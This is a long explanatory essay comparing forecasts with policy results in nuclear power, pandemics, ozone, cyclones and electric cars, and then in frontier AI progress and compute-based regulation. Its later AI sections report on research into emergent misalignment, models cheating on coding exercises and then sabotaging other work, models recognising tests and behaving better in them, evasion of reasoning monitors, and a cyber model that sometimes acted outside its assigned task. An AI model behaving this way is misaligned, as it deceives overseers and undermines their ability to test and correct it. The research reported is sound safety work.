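Too few people finished for the trial to measure the main effect precisely. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the difference in completion runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the novices' chances of finishing without the trial detecting it. In a later analysis that combined the individual tasks, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not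 turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the experts based one risk estimate on a model matching top virologists in a written test. The laboratory trial suggests that such a test can overstate the danger from novices, who may not know what to ask or may spill the sample. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, but the trial did not test that.

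The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session, and by then companies had released newer models. A government that wants a current estimate could pay to keep the laboratory open and test a new group of novices with each major model, using the same tasks and instructions. It would also have to keep recruiting people who use only the internet, because next year's novices may already have learned some biology from a chatbot.

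## Government programmes judged by their forecasts and their results

Researchers can test chatbots on 153 novices, but they cannot randomly assign countries to a nuclear programme or an environmental treaty. The main evidence about policies of that size is what happened in the few existing cases. For each case, it helps to ask separately whether the forecast was right and whether the steering succeeded. All four combinations have occurred.

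| | Steering failed | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Expansion of American nuclear power | Protection of the ozone layer |
| Right forecast or warning | Preparation for a pandemic | Cyclone evacuation in Bangladesh |

These cases show that a government can succeed with a wrong forecast and fail with a right one, but not how often either happens. Suppose 50 of 100 programmes had a right forecast. If 40 of those succeeded, compared with 10 of the other 50, forecast accuracy would seem to matter a lot. If 25 succeeded in each group, it would seem not to matter at all. In both scenarios, someone looking for one example of each combination of forecast and result could find all four.

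### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that American reactors would have a capacity of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) by 2000. A large reactor produces about 1 GW, so this meant roughly 1,000 reactors. Actual capacity was 99 GW in May 1994, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Capacity was about the same in 2000.

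The AEC had some reason for its optimism. In 1962 it had projected 40 GW by 1980, which turned out to be about 10 GW too low. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants*, which covers 1967, describes a surge of new orders and says the AEC repeatedly raised its long-range projection. From 1965 to 1973 utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year. But even at that pace until the early 1990s, they would have had only about 650 reactors by 2000, so the AEC was counting on orders to come even faster.

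Instead the boom ended, with utilities placing their last order of that era in 1978 and never completing any reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* puts the number of cancelled reactors at about 120. The orders had stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the end of the boom. The accident can only have contributed to the later cancellations.

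Much of the error came from the forecast of electricity demand. Until the early 1970s, American demand had doubled about every ten years. At that rate it would have grown nearly sevenfold between 1972 and 2000, but it only slightly more than doubled. Demand was therefore about a third of what the old trend implied, but nuclear capacity was between an eighth and a fifteenth of the forecast, so lower demand explains only part of the gap. Gielecki and Hewlett list several other causes, including rising operating costs, complicated regulation, unsolved waste disposal and local opposition from people who accepted nuclear power in general.

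The government's policies were poorly suited to these problems. It had paid for research on reactors, allowed private firms to own them, and limited what those firms would have to pay after a disaster. These policies made it easier for a utility to build a reactor, but gave it no reason to build one if its customers didn't need the electricity. A reactor also took around ten years to build, so a utility that ordered one in 1973 would learn only in the 1980s whether the order had been a mistake. Collingridge had warned about this combination of large units and long lead times.

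The programme partly succeeded, since nuclear plants supplied 21% of American electricity in 1993. The industry also became much better at running them. After Three Mile Island, plant operators founded an institute to set common standards and share experience, and regulators tightened the safety rules. The average number of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. Operators could count these shutdowns every month and compare themselves with other plants, whereas the planners of the 1970s got almost no feedback until it was too late. Waste disposal was more like the planners' work, with little early feedback. The government planned to open a permanent store for spent fuel in 1998, postponed it to 2003 and then to 2010, and still has no such store.

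### Warnings of a pandemic

In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. In its press release, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), NTI reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100 and warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre in Minnesota.

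The general warning was right, but the ranking soon looked badly wrong, because both countries had far more deaths than many that had scored lower. In April 2020, GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that coming first had never meant being adequately prepared. It pointed out that the index had ranked the United States 175th for access to health care and given it zero for public confidence in the government. That is a fair defence of the warning, but publishers of a ranking can expect readers to focus on which countries come first.

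The first studies were also discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores had more deaths per million people up to July 2020, though the correlation was weak (0.31). But high-scoring countries are usually rich, and rich countries count deaths more completely and have more old people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and death rates also depended on timing. In the large countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier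 outbreaks largely explained the apparent link between higher scores and more deaths.

The most detailed defence of the index is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths beyond what would be normal, so that a country could not look good just by failing to diagnose COVID-19. To adjust for age they calculated

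ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (American COVID-19 death rate × number of people)

The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Suppose two countries each have 20,000 excess deaths, but American rates imply 40,000 deaths in the first, which has an old population, and 10,000 in the second, which has a young one. Their ratios are then 0.5 and 2.

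Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. Among countries with similar incomes, each additional five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 reduction in the ratio. The United States remained an exception. It also came first in the 2021 edition of the index, but had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

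The result depends heavily on who estimated the excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates by the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the relation disappeared. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, according to the GHS Index's summary of the study, but they published the results that went against them.

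Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that a country could save lives by raising its score. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* and also found fewer excess deaths where scores were higher in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 58 and the others 47, so high scores may just be more common in countries that had fewer deaths for other reasons. Jang and colleagues therefore think the index may work better as a measure of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

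The index's components suggest the same. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.60 for government effectiveness and only −0.03 for emergency response operations. A ministry can set up an operations centre much more easily than it can make a whole government effective.

*COVID-19 and the Futility of Control in the Modern World*, a 2020 essay by Andrew Stirling and Ian Scoones, reaches the more radical conclusion that "control does not exist" in the wider world of human affairs, because rich countries were unprepared for a pandemic that experts had confidently predicted for decades. Stirling and Scoones define control as achieving the intended result fully and nothing else, as a light switch does. Hardly any policy meets that standard, and a government that prevents half the deaths has still done something important. They accept that people can influence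 events, and they were writing before the first large vaccine trials had finished. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had some of the lowest mortality ratios in the study by Ledesma and colleagues, who credit fast and coordinated responses, though being islands must also have helped.

The warning was a weak guide to action because it gave no date, so a minister could always postpone the spending, and because it came with few measures that anyone had tried against a disease like COVID-19. Officials can't learn from a pandemic rehearsal whether people will stay at home for months, or how much that will help.

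### The Montreal Protocol

In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone in 100 years if the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) continued to grow at its 1977 rate. Three years later, British scientists reported that October ozone over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30%. Douglass, Newman and Solomon write in *The Antarctic ozone hole* (2014) that nobody had expected such large losses so soon, in that place or at that time of year.

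The models failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole because they left out reactions that happen on cloud particles. Scientists knew that sunlight breaks up CFCs high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone, and they expected the damage at an altitude of about 40 km. They thought most chlorine lower down was bound in harmless compounds. But in the Antarctic winter, clouds form at temperatures below −80°C, and reactions on the cloud particles release the chlorine from those compounds. Once the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys nearly all the ozone between about 16 and 20 km within weeks. A model without these reactions could not have predicted the hole, even with more accurate figures on CFC use.

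When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still debating the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. But they had known since the 1970s that CFCs added chlorine to the upper atmosphere, so they knew that cutting CFCs would help. They were less sure how large the cut should be, and the one in the first treaty, 50% of the main CFCs by the end of the century, was too small.

A rough calculation shows why. The widely used CFC-12 lasts about 102 years in the air, so around 1% of it disappears each year. If yearly emissions equal 5% of the amount already in the air, that amount grows by 4% a year. Halving emissions to 2.5% would still leave it growing by 1.5% a year. Emissions would have to fall by 80% to stop the growth.

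The negotiators had planned for corrections. The treaty requires its members to take account of regular expert assessments, and they can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, lists assessments in 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 that members used in revising the treaty. It counts nine by 2018 and says members receive them before the annual meetings at which they consider changes. In London in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* lists further revisions in 1997, 1999 and 2016. Companies had replaced CFCs with chemicals that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the 2016 revision, agreed in Kigali, dealt with these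 substitutes.

These substitutes made the treaty much easier to accept. People could keep buying refrigerators, and chemical companies could sell the replacements. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had found other propellants. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change.

By the early 2000s the concentrations of CFCs in the lower atmosphere had stopped rising. The news site Silicon Canals reports that nearly 99% of the banned substances are no longer used, that ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066, and that the 2025 hole was the fifth-smallest since 1992. A single year is poor evidence, though, because the size of the hole depends on the weather. Douglass and colleagues attribute the small hole of 2012 to a warm Antarctic winter, not to the treaty. Measurements of the chemicals themselves are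 more reliable, and they have helped with enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although countries claimed to produce almost none. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

Scientists have to estimate the Montreal Protocol's benefit with models, because they cannot observe a world without the treaty. In a simulation by NASA researchers, emissions of CFCs and similar gases grow by 3% a year and 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020. Newer models include the cloud chemistry that the early ones lacked, but the estimate still assumes that without the treaty companies would have kept increasing production for decades, even after the discovery of the ozone hole.

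### Cyclones in Bangladesh

The Bay of Bengal narrows towards Bangladesh, and cyclones push the sea over its low coast. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, list the wind speeds and deaths for 50 years of storms, including these five:

| Year | Wind speed (km/h) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 223 | 500,300 |
| 1991 | 225 | 138,958 |
| 1994 | 200 | 170 |
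| 1997 | 225 | 410 |
| 2007 | 250 | 4,234 |

The 2007 storm, Cyclone Sidr, killed less than 1% as many people as the 1970 storm, although the country's population had roughly doubled.

Better forecasts were only part of the improvement. In 1985 forecasters spotted a severe cyclone early and warned the Bangladeshi coast in time, but about 11,000 people died. Warnings also reached people in 1991, but many stayed at home because they distrusted the warnings, feared burglary or had no shelter nearby. Flooding left only two in five existing shelters usable. At that point Bangladesh belonged with the pandemic in the table, as a case of a good warning followed by a terrible result.

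By 2007 Bangladesh had about 1,500 shelters, each for up to 5,000 people, and more than 20,000 volunteers who spread warnings by megaphone. It had also built embankments and replanted mangrove forests along the coast. Haque and colleagues record deaths from cyclones in 24 of the years between 1960 and 2009, so the government had many chances to learn. The forecasts had to be right only a few days ahead. If a storm turned away, people could go home, though they might be less willing to leave next time.

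Evacuation works by getting people above the water, but nobody has measured how much each part of the programme contributed. Haque and colleagues believe that shelters, embankments and awareness campaigns saved millions of lives, but acknowledge that there is no scientific evidence of these measures' precise effects. "Millions" seems too high for a country that lost about 718,000 people to cyclones in those 50 years, most of them in a single storm.

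Bangladesh may also have been lucky. Alam (2026), in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*, writes that Sidr is the only category-4 cyclone (the second-strongest class) to have hit the country since 1991, though the wind speeds for 1994 and 1997 in the table make this questionable. A storm's path matters as much as its strength, and according to Bishop Grosseteste University's *BGU lecturers suggest improved disaster risk reduction policy for Bangladesh*, every severe cyclone since 1991 has struck either the Sundarbans, a vast mangrove forest, or land further west. Alam also interviewed 362 older household heads near the coast in 2021 and 2022 and found that many still preferred to stay at home or go to a solid house nearby. A direct hit on a crowded coast would be a much harder test than the weak storms of the 2010s.

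The closest available comparison is Myanmar, on the same bay, where Cyclone Nargis struck in May 2008, six months after Sidr. Forecasters abroad had warned of it several days earlier. Its winds were above 200 km/h, and more than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead. Officials passed the warning on badly, had made few plans, and were slow to evacuate people. The storms and coasts differed in other ways, so preparation can't explain the whole gap between 4,000 and 140,000 deaths. Still, the forecast was good enough to save many people if someone had acted on it.

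A few storms dominate any such comparison. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* calculates that the 1991 cyclone and Nargis caused more than two-thirds of cyclone deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2009. A programme can therefore look excellent for 20 years because no severe cyclone has struck.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, required that 2% of the new cars the largest carmakers offered in the state in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant electric cars. The board was trying to force carmakers to develop a technology that wasn't ready, betting that batteries would improve in time.

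In 1995 a panel of battery experts told the California Air Resources Board that nobody would be mass-producing advanced batteries by 1998. The following year, the board dropped its requirements for zero-emission car sales from 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10% target for 2003. Carmakers then challenged the rule in court, and the board let them meet most of what remained with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors built just over 1,100 of its electric EV1, leased them to drivers, and later took most of them back and scrapped them.

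The mandate missed its original target, and the forecast behind it was wrong by more than a decade. Yet by 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric. Supporters say the mandate kept engineers working on electric cars when there was no market for them. They can also point to the credits that carmakers had to buy if they sold too few clean cars. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, but it would have made a loss without the $68 million it earned from selling these credits.

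Sceptics answer that the decisive improvement was the lithium-ion battery, which companies had developed for video cameras and laptops. Tesla also had a large federal loan, its customers received federal tax credits, and China later put far more money into electric cars than California did. Both sides may be right, since a cheap battery and a company willing to put it in a car were both necessary. Comparing California with other states doesn't settle the matter, because several states copied the rule, and the mandate may have affected sales even where it didn't apply, since carmakers sell much the same models everywhere. The case is mixed, and its place in the table depends on whether the goal was 10% in 2003 or a working electric-car industry some day.

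### Conditions that recur

In the two successful programmes, officials in Bangladesh and the members of the Montreal Protocol got usable feedback and could correct a mistake without starting again. People also had an acceptable alternative, such as going to a shelter or buying a refrigerator with a different coolant. The planners of American nuclear power, by contrast, waited a decade for feedback on plants they couldn't easily convert to anything else. In early 2020 governments had daily figures, but infections could double within days, and until there was a vaccine the main alternative to spreading the disease was to stay at home.

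Such patterns are easy to find by accident. Imagine a historian who considers 20 features, each equally likely to be present or absent in any case, and none with any effect. The chance that a given feature is present in both successes and absent from both failures is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 20 fits is

1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72%

The cases alone are therefore weak evidence for these conditions. The argument for fast feedback is stronger, because the thermostat and shower examples show why delay makes control harder. The importance of substitutes has less theory behind it here, but it fits what happened in California, where the board had to relax its rules when there was no good battery and could tighten them again once there was one.

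Jay Forrester, who pioneered the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth*, used similar methods on very different systems, so his career offers a rough check on those methods. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* describes how managers at a General Electric refrigerator factory asked him for help in 1956 because shortages kept turning into gluts. Forrester found that each warehouse and shop exaggerated small changes in demand when ordering. He got the factory to plan from long-term sales and sped up the flow of information, and the swings became smaller. In most scenarios of his later world model, living standards were in irreversible decline by 2025, but the world economy is now about five times as large as in 1970. One of his former students objects, in a comment on the article, that Forrester never claimed his scenarios were accurate predictions.

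Works in Progress concludes that this kind of analysis works best on systems that have few parts, don't change, and allow repeated attempts at a fix. It puts the upper limit at about the size of the refrigerator business, with its factory, warehouse, distributors and shops. The Montreal Protocol suggests the limit is less strict. It covers the whole atmosphere and nearly every country, but fairly few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, so governments didn't have to understand or direct everyone who owned a refrigerator.

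Being able to reverse a policy also helps its opponents. California's regulators eventually tightened the mandate to require nearly all new cars to have no exhaust emissions by 2035. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump blocked that rule, and California sued.

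## What has been predicted and what has been controlled in advanced AI

California has been revising its electric-car rules since 1990. The first laws on advanced AI are about two years old, so there is much less history to judge them by. These laws mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Researchers have predicted some overall measures of these models' progress very well, but have been much worse at predicting a new model's specific abilities and behavior, the things regulators most want to control.

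### The smooth curve of training loss

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. The training loss is the average over all these predictions of the logarithmic score used in forecasting tournaments, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A loss of 2.0 means that p is typically about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means that it is about 15%.

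In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common form of the curve is

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and researchers estimate a, b and c from small models. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the second term by the same percentage. No amount of compute removes c, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.

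OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Few of the official forecasts of energy or construction costs were as accurate. But OpenAI's researchers, like engineers who predict the orbits of their own satellites, were forecasting a system they had built, and they had chosen its design and training data.

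Useful abilities were harder to forecast than a model's loss. OpenAI also predicted, mostly accurately, what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, but only after setting aside the 15 hardest. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its result, but GPT-4 reversed that trend and did very well.

### A trend that held after it had broken

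Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' abilities rather than their loss. The index combines at least four test results per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on any single test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

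The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. The rise has been regular. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 162.4 for 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5.

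The same method would have failed two years earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. A line through those points gives 133.4 for June 2026, which is 29 points too low. After GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. Extending the trend predicted scores well after that change but poorly before it, as it did for American gas production before and after shale. The index does not show when the next such change will come.

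AI progress may already have accelerated. The research organization METR spent almost three months examining internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. METR's researchers considered both figures very uncertain. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a speed-up is much harder to see in released models alone, because companies also have stronger unreleased models. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

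Outsiders cannot check this result because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A government that relied on the public index would see steady progress, while one that relied on METR's report would have to take the doubling on trust.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index score. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other researchers at METR, define the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They had skilled people do programming and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model:

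P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The model then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less. A time horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that someone can hand over an hour's work and stop checking it. The hour is also the time a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

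The 2025 study put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and got a doubling time that depends heavily on the starting year:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
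| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 294-fold |

All three trends are exponential, so a forecaster who knows only that progress is exponential could still be off by a factor of more than 20 after two years.

METR's time-horizon measurement begins to fail when models can do nearly all the tasks. In January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Changing the tasks and testing software alone raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

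In November METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warning that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

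The difference plausibly comes from how developers now improve models, which is largely through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best when a computer can immediately check the result, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

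METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most valuable labour and reports that AI does worse on messier ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares those charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes at these companies are far shorter than the extrapolated trend implies, and that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found a speed-up, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Both could be true if AI helps most with the parts of research that a computer can check.

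### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A smooth trend in the average can hide sudden changes in what a model is able to do. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the model has to get all of them right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

Someone who measures only completed tasks can miss gradual improvement in the single steps, and see almost nothing for a long time before a useful or dangerous product appears. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University argued that many abilities of language models seemed sudden for this reason, and that finer measures would make them predictable. A finer measure helps only if the forecaster knows in advance which steps matter and can measure them separately, and nobody had a list of the steps in every task that later models could do.

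Abilities also improve unevenly. In July 2026, when frontier models were finding software vulnerabilities that specialists had missed, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complicated board game. An index score would not have revealed this combination of strength and weakness. The experts and superforecasters who underestimated AI's results in mathematics and programming did so even though they could look at overall trends.

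### Behaviour after further training

After the initial training on text, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and writes better code. A February 2025 study provided striking evidence that nobody can reliably predict the effects of this further training. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics. On a selection of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for enslaving humanity, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

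The researchers found this effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they gave other AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Few would have thought that the users' reason for requesting the code mattered, but the same insecure code did not make the model misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class.

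Researchers then made quick progress on a problem they hadn't foreseen. In June 2025 a team at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good answers largely undid the damage. In November a team at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises also became more likely to sabotage other work. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The team could change its method, measure the result and try again within weeks, which gave it feedback that planners of nuclear power lacked.

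Feedback of this kind requires bad behaviour to show up in tests.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The score was how often a randomly chosen test was rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and people scored 92%.

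Such a skill distorts test results if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Let r be the rate of misbehaviour in real use and q the share of tests the model recognises. If it always behaves well in those, testers will observe

measured rate = r × (1 − q)

A model that misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but never when it recognises a test, will misbehave in 4% of tests if it recognises a fifth of them, and in 0.5% if it recognises nine-tenths. The second model will look eight times as safe as the first, although both behave the same in use. Running more tests of the same kind would make each estimate more precise without correcting the error.

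In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop OpenAI's o3 model from secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and this belief made it behave better. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

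Newer models have made tests of AI behaviour harder to rely on. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, says the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that safety is getting worse, since he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His inference follows if the newer model hides a larger share of its misbehaviour during tests, because similar scores would then mean that it misbehaves more overall. The signs OpenAI observed may not show this, since a model may mention tests more often without recognising them more often.

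Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in one OpenAI test with a tempting target outside the assigned task, the company's specialised model GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. The violation rate fell by a factor of almost 80. Either better behaviour or better recognition of traps could explain the drop. Even if it is all better behaviour, a million runs at this rate would include about 700 violations.

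The same weakness affects tests of ability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, warns that tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. For example, a model may have seen the questions during training. Sarma and colleagues add that leading tests often become too easy for the best models within two years of publication. A regulator who wrote a test score into law would need a way to keep replacing the test.

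### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators in Europe and California avoided that problem by basing legal thresholds on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

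A developer can estimate compute before training starts, with the approximate formula

compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word parts in the training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them and was trained on 15.6 trillion word parts, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations. This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

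Compute had other advantages as a legal criterion. It is a single number, which a developer cannot easily change by having a model answer test questions badly on purpose. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which can't afford that much compute. And because training loss had fallen smoothly as compute increased, lawmakers had reason to expect that models trained with more compute would be more capable. The thresholds therefore rely on a forecast that had been accurate for years.

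Later training methods weakened the link between compute and ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had made by training its earlier model V3 further. The formula above, applied to the parameters V3 uses for each word, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3's training, or a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training at $294,000, around 5% of the cost it had reported for V3. On Epoch's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, which puts R1 ahead of GPT-4.5 at 137.6. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out a month after R1.

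R1 also does well because it reasons at length before answering, which takes compute every time someone uses it. Under both laws, further training counts towards the thresholds, but the compute a model uses to answer does not. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

Even without such methods, more and more models of a given ability will fall below a fixed compute threshold as researchers find better algorithms. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, abilities that once took 10^25 operations would after two years take about 1.3 × 10^24, an eighth as much.

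The thresholds are still useful because they cover the companies with the best models, which use far more compute than either threshold. The European Commission can also change its threshold or place a particular model under the rules for other reasons, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous. Compute is a reasonable way to choose whom to inspect but a poor measure of what inspectors will find, and neither law relies on it alone to judge that.

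### Company frameworks as triggers

The laws rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks to decide what to do about a particular model. These frameworks use triggers, which are observable conditions set in advance that lead to a stated action or review. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company has to apply certain safeguards before it continues. Triggers are attractive when forecasts are poor because nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point.

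Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to hold back any model that lacks the required safeguards. He objects that their safety policies assume prevention will work and contain little about how companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals should act together when it fails. In experiments in which players had to pay to avoid a shared catastrophe, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger point was. Mengesha thinks AI companies face the same problem, because they disagree about how much risk is too much and can't tell how the others would respond.

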